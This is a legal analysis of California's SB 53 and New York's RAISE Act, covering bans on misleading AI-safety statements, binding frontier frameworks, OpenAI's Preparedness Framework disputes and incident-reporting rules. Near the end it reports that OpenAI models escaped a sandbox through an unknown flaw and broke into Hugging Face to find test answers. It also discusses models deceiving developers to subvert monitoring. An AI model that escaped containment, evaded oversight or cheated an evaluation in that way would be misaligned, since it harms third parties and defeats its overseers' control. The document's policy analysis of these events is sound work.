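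The amendment removed New York's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, but it mostly made the rule on false statements stricter. Under the original wording, a chief executive who carelessly told a television audience that a model was harmless would not have broken that rule, both because the executive did not know the claim was false and because the claim was not made in a required document. Under the amended wording, the same interview could be a violation. The amendment did weaken the rule on omissions. Under the original wording, a developer that knowingly left a bad result out of a required document would have broken the rule directly. Now the state would have to show that the omission made the rest of the document misleading, or rely on the separate duty to publish results.

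### What courts might borrow from securities law

No court appears to have interpreted either ban as of early December 2026, and New York's does not take effect until January. The nearest thing to a test case is a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its experimental models in secure environments with robust monitoring. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents running on those models escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

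The statutes cited on the complaint's first page are California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a court could decide whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading without interpreting SB 53. The unfair competition law also has some advantages for the state. It applies to statements likely to deceive the public, does not require the state to connect them to a possible disaster with more than 50 victims, and has nothing like SB 53's good-faith exception.

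Courts may turn to securities law for more detailed guidance, since judges there have argued for decades over the words "material" and "misleading". The cases below interpret federal rules that protect investors and do not bind anyone deciding what SB 53 or the RAISE Act means.

#### Materiality

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), shareholders had voted on selling their company to a firm that already owned about a third of it. They complained that the company had not told them enough about that firm's influence. The Supreme Court ruled that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must have "significantly altered the 'total mix'" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test, which asked whether a shareholder *might* find the fact important,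 partly because companies afraid of liability would then bury shareholders in trivia.

*Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) addressed when facts about uncertain events are material. Basic had denied three times that it was negotiating a merger when it was. To decide whether such talks are material, the Court weighed the probability of the event against its magnitude. This test suits catastrophic risk well. If a developer's analysts estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will contribute to an attack killing a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths. An event of that size could easily be material even if it is unlikely, so the developer could not excuse hiding the estimate just by saying that the attack probably won't happen.

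The analogy leaves open whose judgment counts. Securities law uses the judgment of a reasonable investor, but SB 53 protects no particular buyer. In its findings, the California Legislature wanted accurate information for "the government and the public", who may care about different things. A model's ability to correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure might matter a great deal to a state official planning for an epidemic, even if it means little to an ordinary user. If the ban is to serve the purpose in the findings, a fact should count as material if it would matter to the official. California's consumer cases might support this. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), about locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.", the state's Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable person would attach importance to the claim in deciding what to do.

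#### Omissions and half-truths

A *pure omission* is silence about a subject. A *half-truth* is an accurate statement that misleads because of what the speaker left out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), a company that stored heavy fuel oil had not discussed a coming international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel that threatened demand for its tanks. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b), the main federal rule against misleading investors, prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions, even if another rule required the company to disclose the omitted information. The Court illustrated the difference with a child who ate a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, and telling them only that he had dessert is a half-truth.

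The case for excusing pure omissions is at least as strong under SB 53, since a developer can break the ban only by making a "statement". A company that never mentions biological weapons has not made a misleading statement about them. Omissions from a required document are harder to classify. Large developers must summarize their assessments and the results, so a reader can reasonably assume that a list of four assessments is complete. If the developer left out a fifth assessment on which the model did badly, it has broken the duty to publish results, and the list is arguably also a half-truth. *Macquarie* does not settle whether it is one, because the Court declined to define half-truths.

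#### Opinions

Most claims about catastrophic risk are partly opinion, because nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened. The leading case on statements of opinion is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, said in a share offering that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare over payments it had received from those companies, and investors argued that the stated belief was false.

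The Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But readers expect an opinion to have some basis, so even a sincere one may mislead them. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the federal government takes the opposite view. The Court also warned that an opinion is not misleading merely because the speaker knew of a fact against it, since reasonable people form opinions from mixed evidence.

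If a developer says its model is safe and sincerely believes it, but has hardly checked, the statement is misleading because it implies a basis the developer lacks. The good-faith exception does not protect the developer, because the statement was unreasonable.

#### Puffery

*Puffery* is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. After Firestone tires failed on Ford's vehicles, shareholders sued Ford over its general statements about quality and safety. In 2004 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that these statements were puffery.

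Massey Energy made more specific claims and fared worse in court. An explosion at its Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Shareholders alleged that Massey had used incorrect injury rates to present its safety record as improving and better than the industry's, while it was accumulating serious safety violations. In 2012 a federal judge let the case go ahead. A ruling at that stage assumes the shareholders' allegations are true without deciding whether they are, but it shows that statements about safety can be material when a company backs them with numbers. Such statements can matter even more if the company has had a disaster before, as Massey had in 2006, because investors then have reason to pay close attention.

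### Six invented statements

Suppose that a large frontier developer makes each of the following statements about a new model.

The statement "Our model poses no catastrophic risk" is false under the statutory definition only if there was a foreseeable and material risk that the model would contribute to one of the listed disasters. To prove that, the state would need evidence of danger that may not exist. It could more easily argue that the statement is misleading if the company never ran the relevant tests or got ambiguous results, because a flat denial implies that the company has strong grounds for it. The exception would protect an honest company with thorough tests even if it was wrong, though it would be wiser to describe the tests and what they found.

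The statement "We believe the risk is low" is unlawful if the company does not believe it. Following *Omnicare*, it is also misleading if the belief lacks the basis that readers would expect, for example because the company tested only an earlier, weaker version, or because its own evaluators had refused to endorse the conclusion. "Low" is imprecise, so the company could easily defend the word if its internal estimate of the probability of disaster was one in a million, but not if it was one in ten.

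On its own, "We take safety seriously" is almost certainly puffery, even if the company spends very little on safety. It also contains no definite claim about managing catastrophic risk. If the company adds "which is why we never release a model until outside experts have tested it", it makes a claim that can be checked, and that claim is unlawful if the company released a model last spring without outside testing.

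"We completed every test in our framework" is a plain statement of fact under the rule on frameworks. It is false if the company skipped a test, but the gap must also be material. Skipping the only test of whether the model can evade human control would be material, while skipping a duplicate run of an easy test might not be. The company could invoke the exception if it reasonably relied on a record that wrongly showed the test as finished. If the framework's wording is unclear, as OpenAI said of its own in an early dispute over SB 53 that Fortune (2026) reported, the company might also argue that it read the promise honestly and reasonably.

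A developer might write, "Outside experts tested the model for biological misuse and reported no serious problems." This statement could be true word for word and still be a misleading half-truth, if the experts had two days, could not test the model with its refusals switched off, and told the company that they could not reach a conclusion. The developer need not publish every complaint an evaluator makes, but it can't use the experts' reputation while hiding a limit on their testing that would have changed what readers concluded from it.

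A developer might write, "If a model crosses our danger threshold, we will stop training it." This promise conveys a present intention, although a promise about the future is neither true nor false in the ordinary way. California's general law of deceit has long covered promises the speaker never intended to keep. This one would be misleading if the board had already decided to continue training anyway, or if the company had no way to notice that a model had crossed the threshold. If the company meant what it said and changed its mind a year later, the original statement was lawful. If the promise appears in the company's framework, breaking it is a separate violation.

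The company that makes the vaguest of these statements runs the least risk, however little it does about safety.

### Whether the ban discourages candor

A developer can break this ban only by speaking, so it may decide to speak less. Its lawyers might cut a frank paragraph from a blog post, or tell the chief executive not to discuss catastrophic risk on podcasts. They gain nothing if the public learns more, and they may have to answer for a sentence that turns out to be wrong. They also have reason to prefer slogans to numbers, because slogans are harder to prove false.

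The bans could discourage warnings as well as reassurance, because overstating a catastrophic risk is as false as understating it, and neither state limited its ban to statements that make a model look safe. If a researcher holds the minority view that the company's next model could be disastrous, the company may worry that a judge would find that view unreasonable. The bans would then most discourage statements that depart from conventional opinion, some of which may be the most useful.

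Defenders of the ban can reply that large developers are not free to stay silent, because they must still publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Within those documents, the ban does much more good than harm. Without it, a developer could meet the duty to publish with reassuring falsehoods, and readers would have little reason to trust even the honest reports.

Honest speakers also have more protection than the objection implies. A researcher who says "I think there is a one in ten chance of disaster, and here is why" has given an opinion and its basis. If courts follow *Omnicare*, the statement is not false merely because most experts disagree. The exception covers it regardless, provided the opinion is sincere and the reasoning respectable. A company may still prefer to avoid the dispute.

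AI companies already had plenty of reasons to avoid the subject, including concerns about customers, investors and other kinds of lawsuit. That answers only part of the objection, because one more reason could still affect what they say.

The duty to publish does not cover interviews, podcasts or voluntary essays, where a company can say nothing about catastrophic risk without breaking either law. It also does little to make smaller frontier developers candid, because their transparency reports need not mention danger. Nobody knows how much the ban on false or misleading statements has reduced candor in these places, and it would be difficult to measure because outsiders don't see what a company's lawyers delete. That loss has to be weighed against the lies that the ban prevents in the same places, which are just as hard to count.

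Regulators could help by explaining what is safe to say. They might state, for instance, that a sincere estimate of risk is not misleading if the speaker gives its basis and main uncertainties. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the amended RAISE Act as allowing New York to do this by rule, but developers in California may have to wait for a court to decide a case.

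## The developer's published framework as a binding promise

Before 2026, an AI company that broke its own safety policy usually risked only bad publicity. SB 53 made these policies enforceable by requiring every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The company still decides what to promise, but California's Attorney General can now sue if it breaks the promise, even if nobody was hurt. The RAISE Act will have the same effect in New York from January.

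A company's duty to comply with its framework is stricter than the ban on misleading statements, which covers only material falsehoods and exempts honest, reasonable ones. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, puts neither limit on the duty to comply. A company that honestly misreads its framework and skips a required test has still broken the law, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. The duty also covers promises that the Legislature never asked for, such as a commitment that the company's chief scientist will interview every outside evaluator in person.

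### Ten required subjects and no minimum standard

A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. New York's list is the same.

| What the framework must describe | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| Incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices | Which standards to use, and how closely to follow them |
| Defining and assessing thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie and which tests show that a model has crossed one |
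| Applying mitigations based on those assessments | Which safeguards each threshold triggers |
| Reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company | Who does the review, and what result would stop the release |
| Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | How often to use them, and how much access they get |
| Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report | How large a modification has to be |
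| Securing unreleased model weights | How capable a thief the security has to withstand |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How closely to watch for them |
| Governing the company so that it carries out these processes | Who is in charge, and whether anyone independent checks |
| Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | How often to assess it, and what to do about the results |

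None of the ten listed matters comes with a required test, a threshold or an acceptable level of risk. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that could help a novice make a known pathogen until outside experts have spent three months trying to defeat its safeguards. Suppose another sets its threshold at the ability to design a new pandemic virus, and promises "appropriate" safeguards above it. Both have probably complied, because both have described how they approach thresholds and mitigations. But a company that skipped one of the ten matters would plainly have published a deficient framework.

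### What the company reports about each model

The framework describes a general process, and the transparency report describes how the company applied it to a particular model. The statute requires little in the report even from large developers, which need only summarize their assessments and results. They must also disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could do this by naming two firms and the number of weeks they worked, without giving the firms' opinion of the model. But if the outside work was one of the assessments under the framework, the company must also summarize the results of that work.

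Some companies publish much more than the minimum. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a model built for programming, covers three kinds of hacking test: competition puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications, and multi-step operations in a simulated network. OpenAI disclosed that it had run only 34 of the 40 web-application challenges because of technical problems, and that its simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack. These details help readers judge how far to trust the scores. SB 53 encourages disclosures at the level of industry best practice but does not require them.

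The internal-use summary covers risks that the public can't see, such as a model sabotaging the company's own research. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's web page for the law, links to a portal where developers submit these summaries confidentially. Very few people will read them, because Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and its yearly public report covers only critical safety incidents. SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the Legislature and other agencies, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. In New York, the amended text from the State Senate lets the DFS office send the summaries to other government bodies and directs it to consider sending them to the state's Attorney General.

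Neither act requires an official to routinely compare a developer's redacted public framework with the full text, which the developer keeps. A developer could therefore redact the most important threshold in its framework. The threshold would presumably still bind the developer, but outsiders could not tell whether a model had crossed it.

### Rewriting the promise

The yearly review requires updates only "as appropriate", so a large developer can review its framework and change nothing. If it makes a material change, nobody has to approve it, and neither legislature set a standard for the justification that the developer must publish within 30 days. "Our competitors dropped this test, and keeping it would put us at a disadvantage" would be enough if it were true, but it could violate the ban on misleading statements if it were a pretext.

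The text supports two readings of when a change to the framework takes effect. Because the deadline for publishing a change falls after the change itself, a company might argue that it can drop a test on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and tell the public three weeks later. The state could answer that the company must comply with the framework it has *published*, so the old version binds it until the new one is online. A company can avoid the question by publishing the change before acting on it.

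Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, removed the commitment to do this unilaterally. Anthropic's main stated reason was that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would be less able to do safety research. It also argued that tests for dangerous capabilities are often inconclusive, and that one company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone.

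SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from removing the pause commitment from its scaling policy. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law in December 2025 and described the scaling policy as voluntary. Even if the commitment had been in the statutory framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and the reasons for the change. Anthropic's reasons deserve to be taken seriously, particularly the one about competitors, but much worse reasons would also have met the requirement.

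Contract lawyers call a promise *illusory* if the person making it can cancel it at will, and courts generally refuse to enforce one. Promises under SB 53 are somewhat firmer, because the company has to cancel them publicly and cancelling doesn't excuse a breach that has already happened. But a commitment to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive, which is also when the company has the most reason to cancel it.

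### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the duty to comply came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that the release lacked safeguards required by OpenAI's own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation and the company's reply.

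The dispute was about OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". For each level, a table lists the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards that OpenAI will apply. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The disputed safeguards were those against *misalignment*, which protect against a model deceiving its developer or working against the developer's intentions. OpenAI made them depend on *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

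| Where | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards column | Safeguards against misalignment must meet the High standard "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Framework, risk column | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass monitoring or containment could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk |
| System card, as Nolan reported it | The extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

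The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as the promise and finds no condition about autonomy in it. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the system card only clarified what it had always meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed with the Midas Project and wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard responds to a risk listed beside it. The only risk in that row that involves a model evading control has the autonomy condition attached. At least one outsider had also been unsure. An earlier LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed misalignment safeguards as something High cyber capability triggers, but added "probably".

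The critics' reading is still slightly better. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and a High capability in any category. If the cybersecurity row also required autonomy, it would add little to that rule. OpenAI also made autonomy an explicit trigger in that rule, and could have done the same in the cybersecurity row if it had wanted to.

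Winning this argument would not have been enough to prove a violation. The disputed safeguard applies to "large-scale internal deployment", not to public release, and the framework does not define "large-scale". The state would have had to show how heavily OpenAI's own staff were using the model and which protections were in place at the time, neither of which is visible to outsiders.

OpenAI also treated doubt about two capabilities in opposite ways, which led to more safeguards for one and fewer for the other. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. But it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because the model "did not demonstrate" it on indirect tests, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already topped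 benchmarks for autonomous work. SB 53 does not prevent a company from assigning the burden of proof differently for each risk in its own framework.

If the matter reached a court, OpenAI's claim of ambiguity would be a good defense to a charge of misleading the public about compliance, because of the good-faith exception. It would be a weaker defense to a charge of failing to comply, because the court would have to decide what the sentence means. California courts often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, and the Legislature directed that SB 53 "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". OpenAI could respond that a framework is not a contract and that a company should not pay penalties under a rule it could not have understood, although OpenAI wrote the sentence itself.

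The state might also argue that what OpenAI presented in the system card as a clarification was a change to the framework. If the change was material, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the revised framework and a justification.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed.

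### Whether OpenAI's models had become "Critical"

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several safety experts argued at least one of the models must have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity capability. At that level, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security.

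A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit *zero-day* flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, with no human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the breach met the threshold on a plain reading, since the models had worked alone over a weekend and chained several zero-day flaws together. But he acknowledged that "of all severity levels" was unclear and might require control over the deepest part of an operating system. The other test avoids that phrase, but people could still dispute whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was new. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the breach fell below the threshold, OpenAI needed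 to explain how the threshold worked.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report. In a letter dated 4 August and published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), state attorneys general faulted the company for not confirming that its test environment was isolated. Three days later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High. The other was an unreleased model that OpenAI never publicly named and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later described a different model, Astra, as the first it had *designated* Critical. The unnamed model therefore never received that label, though it may have met the definition.

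Astra was a more direct test of the promise to halt. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which had played no part in the breach. It paused any work on the model that did not yet meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown in development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run, but some training of Astra met the new requirements. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical designation and said it judged the safeguards good enough for release.

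This was costly and probably useful, but it was not a complete halt. OpenAI could reply that it never promised one in these circumstances. The commitment lasts only until the company has *specified* the standards, which might take only a few hours. OpenAI announced stricter controls the day after it concluded that Astra might be Critical. It could also argue that "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", although in February it had treated the same doubt as enough to apply the High safeguards.

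Johnston pointed out that a model that had attacked a company for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so even OpenAI's own reading of its framework now required the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI partly answered this in later posts. It said its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs and had not covered every use of its models with tools. It also concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, which implies that the test lacked them. The framework does not say whether a test counts as a "large-scale internal deployment."

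By July, however, a breach of the Preparedness Framework might no longer have breached SB 53. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) had announced a new document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53, and reserves the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. It defines its top level of cyber capability, Tier 3, in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, but does not promise to halt development when a model reaches it.

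OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework still has some legal force, because the ban on misleading statements applies to whatever a company says about managing catastrophic risk. The state could sue OpenAI for claiming to have followed the framework when it knew it had not, but would probably have no case if OpenAI announced that it was ignoring the framework.

### Do enforceable promises reward vague ones?

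These episodes suggest an objection to the whole design. If the state can punish a company only for breaking precise promises, a sensible company will make vague ones, and the law would then lower the quality of the policies it was meant to enforce.

The argument's first premise, that each precise promise adds legal risk while a vague one adds hardly any, is largely true under SB 53. A company that promises "four weeks of outside testing" breaks the law if it allows three, while a company that promises "outside testing as appropriate" can allow none and argue that none was appropriate. As supporters of the law can point out, the ten required subjects prevent a company from escaping risk by silence, but a company can address a subject without committing itself to anything. New York's requirement to describe matters "in detail" gives the state more grounds to challenge vague language.

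The next premise is that the company controls the framework's wording. The ban on misleading statements limits this control somewhat, since a company that publicly presents a loose framework as strict may mislead people about how it manages risk. But the ban does not apply to a company that writes a loose framework and does not overstate how strict it is.

The argument also assumes that precision benefits a company too little to outweigh the risk, and the replies to this assumption are stronger. Every large developer has to publish on the same ten subjects, so a journalist or a corporate customer can compare their frameworks line by line. Firm commitments may help a company win cautious customers and recruit researchers who care about safety. OpenAI's conduct in August is some evidence that reputation matters. It held back valuable training and, according to Axios, presented the slowdown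 as something its framework required, even though the commitment to halt appeared only in its voluntary framework. The breach itself gave OpenAI other reasons to slow down, so the framework doesn't fully explain the decision.

Concern for reputation can also push companies toward vagueness. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI in February because the Preparedness Framework contained a sentence definite enough to quote. A rival whose framework made no definite commitments would have avoided the bad press. Companies benefit from precision in public comparisons only if readers penalize a missing promise about as heavily as a broken one, and broken promises are more newsworthy.

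Whether companies actually respond to these incentives is an empirical question, and OpenAI's two documents offer a small test.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that can attack well-defended systems unaided | Halt development until the company has specified adequate standards | No consequence specific to this tier |
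| Model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | Named standards for security, misuse and misalignment safeguards | "Appropriate" mitigations that bring risk to "acceptable levels" |
| Size of harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

In the first two rows, the document that OpenAI names as binding under SB 53 is looser than the voluntary one. The binding document is also loose on other subjects. Under it, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". It does not explain when a model counts as "substantially modified", which the state could reasonably call an omission, because SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company decides this.

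The newer document does contain firm commitments. OpenAI promises to run a suite of evaluations before deploying any model within its scope, to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and not to deploy a model whose risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. The state could enforce the first two fairly easily, but enforcing the last depends on what OpenAI considers acceptable. OpenAI also had an innocent reason to write a separate document, since it needed definitions that matched both California and European Union law. One result, shown in the third row of the table, is that the framework covers much smaller disasters.

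Vagueness also predates the law. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analyzed the older document and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They posted the paper on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. So enforceability did not create the vagueness. The two documents are consistent with the claim that it makes the vagueness worse, but showing this would take a comparison across several developers, before and after January 2026.

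The obvious remedy is for a legislature to write some of the promises itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked for something like this in August 2026. The company wanted SB 53 to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but thought they might be necessary anyway.

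According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one choice California still has to make in carrying out the law is how detailed frameworks should be. But Cal OES has no general power to write rules, so a binding minimum level of detail would probably require a new statute or a court ruling on what it means to "describe" an approach. In New York, the DFS office could set a minimum by issuing a rule on what "in detail" requires.

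## Which incidents must be reported

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require every frontier developer, large or small, to report a **critical safety incident** to the state. The definition is narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, and the California office that receives these reports concluded that OpenAI did not have to file one.

### Four kinds of incident

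California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words (AGORA; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois uses the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the research institute LawAI (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

| What happens | Harm required | An event that falls just outside |
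|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | Spies copy the weights and have not yet used them |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | On the usual reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An unsupervised model does $600 million in damage and hurts nobody |
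| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | A model runs on rented computers for a month, out of reach, and hurts nobody |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | None | A model ignores its restrictions openly |

The first three categories require actual harm. In the first and third, one minor injury is enough, but property damage doesn't count. The theft of a frontier model's weights may be the worst security failure a developer can suffer, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Yet the developer doesn't have to report the theft until someone gets hurt.

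The second category is ambiguous. Suppose a frontier model gives expert help to a man who releases a chemical weapon in a railway station, and three people die because most passengers had already left. The state could argue that a catastrophic risk materialized and caused the deaths. The developer could answer that a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties, which did not materialize. Arnold and Llerena read the wording as the developer does. That reading fits the word "materialization" better, but the state's reading would make the duty more useful.

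Arnold and Llerena object that governments would learn little from a law that required reports only after mass casualties. Their objection is slightly too strong, because people may know about a disaster without knowing that a model contributed to it. But such a report comes too late to prevent the first disaster.

Only the fourth category covers a warning sign. It excludes behavior that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer can test whether a model will deceive it without having to report every time the model does.

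### When the clock starts

California requires a developer to report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer either determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

The second New York trigger prevents a delay that California's wording may allow. Suppose security staff find on a Monday that a model has been faking its activity records, and the company's lawyers take three weeks to decide whether this was a critical safety incident. In New York, the 72 hours probably began on Monday. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered only a strange event on Monday and didn't discover a critical safety incident until the lawyers finished. A court might reject that argument because it would let a slow legal review extend the deadline indefinitely.

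Under both acts, the reporting deadline starts to run only when the developer learns of an incident, and neither act sets a minimum level of monitoring. A developer that monitors its models poorly will therefore have fewer incidents to report.

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, but does not have to tell Cal OES or the DFS office specifically. This rule also has a gap, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If an escaped model starts interfering with a hospital's equipment but nobody has been hurt yet, the escape does not meet the third category. The 24-hour duty would apply only if the model had also deceived its developer as the fourth category describes, or if another category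 applied. Any reasonable developer would call the hospital anyway, and other laws might require it to.

Cal OES and the DFS office may each let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the federal reports.

### What a report contains and who sees it

The reporting forms in both states must ask for four things:

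- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model.

Neither statute requires the developer to report how the incident happened, who else it affected, or whether it could happen again. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend the report but doesn't have to, so a two-paragraph report could be the only one the state gets. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know about a serious incident, including how long the developer took to notice it, whether it had seen earlier signs, and under what conditions it will resume testing. They argue that agencies need power to investigate because nobody can list all the right questions in advance.

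In California, Cal OES takes these reports through the same confidential portal as internal-use summaries. The public can use it too, so a company attacked by a model could report the attack. But the company would have to explain why the event qualifies, which may depend on whether the model deceived a developer the company can't identify. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

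California's Attorney General or Cal OES can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets and security. New York's DFS office can share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. Neither list includes private companies. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have clear authority to warn businesses that have the same vulnerability.

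From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not expressly require Cal OES to publish this report, although reports to the Legislature are normally public. If Cal OES has reviewed only one or two incidents, it will find it hard to describe them without identifying the developer, so the first report may contain very little. New York's yearly report starts in 2028 and can include anything the DFS office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could discuss near misses that no developer had to report.

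### Keeping quiet and lying

A developer may stay silent about an event outside the four categories, but lying about it can still be illegal. Suppose a large developer's model gets out of its test environment and breaks into a university's network, but hurts nobody and deceives nobody at the company. The developer need not report this to either state, and its chief executive can decline to answer a journalist's questions. But if the executive says that none of the company's models has ever left a test environment, the ban on false statements probably applies, because keeping dangerous models contained is part of managing catastrophic risk.

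A lie about containment can fall under the ban on false statements even if the escape was too minor to report, because the two rules have different tests. Under the fourth category, the model's conduct must *demonstrate* a materially increased catastrophic risk. The ban requires only that a materially false or misleading statement be *about* catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. This difference answers the objection a developer might raise, that an escape too minor to report must be too minor to concern catastrophic risk. A lie about a chatbot that leaked customers' email addresses would usually meet neither test.

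Other disclosure duties may also reveal an unreported event. If the escape happened in an assessment under a large developer's framework, it belongs in the results summarized in the transparency report. But a model that never goes on sale gets no such report, so the state might learn of the escape only from a confidential internal-use summary, and only if the developer had treated it as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk.

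### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from agents running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

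OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack. For the test, it switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, apparently without a person telling them to.

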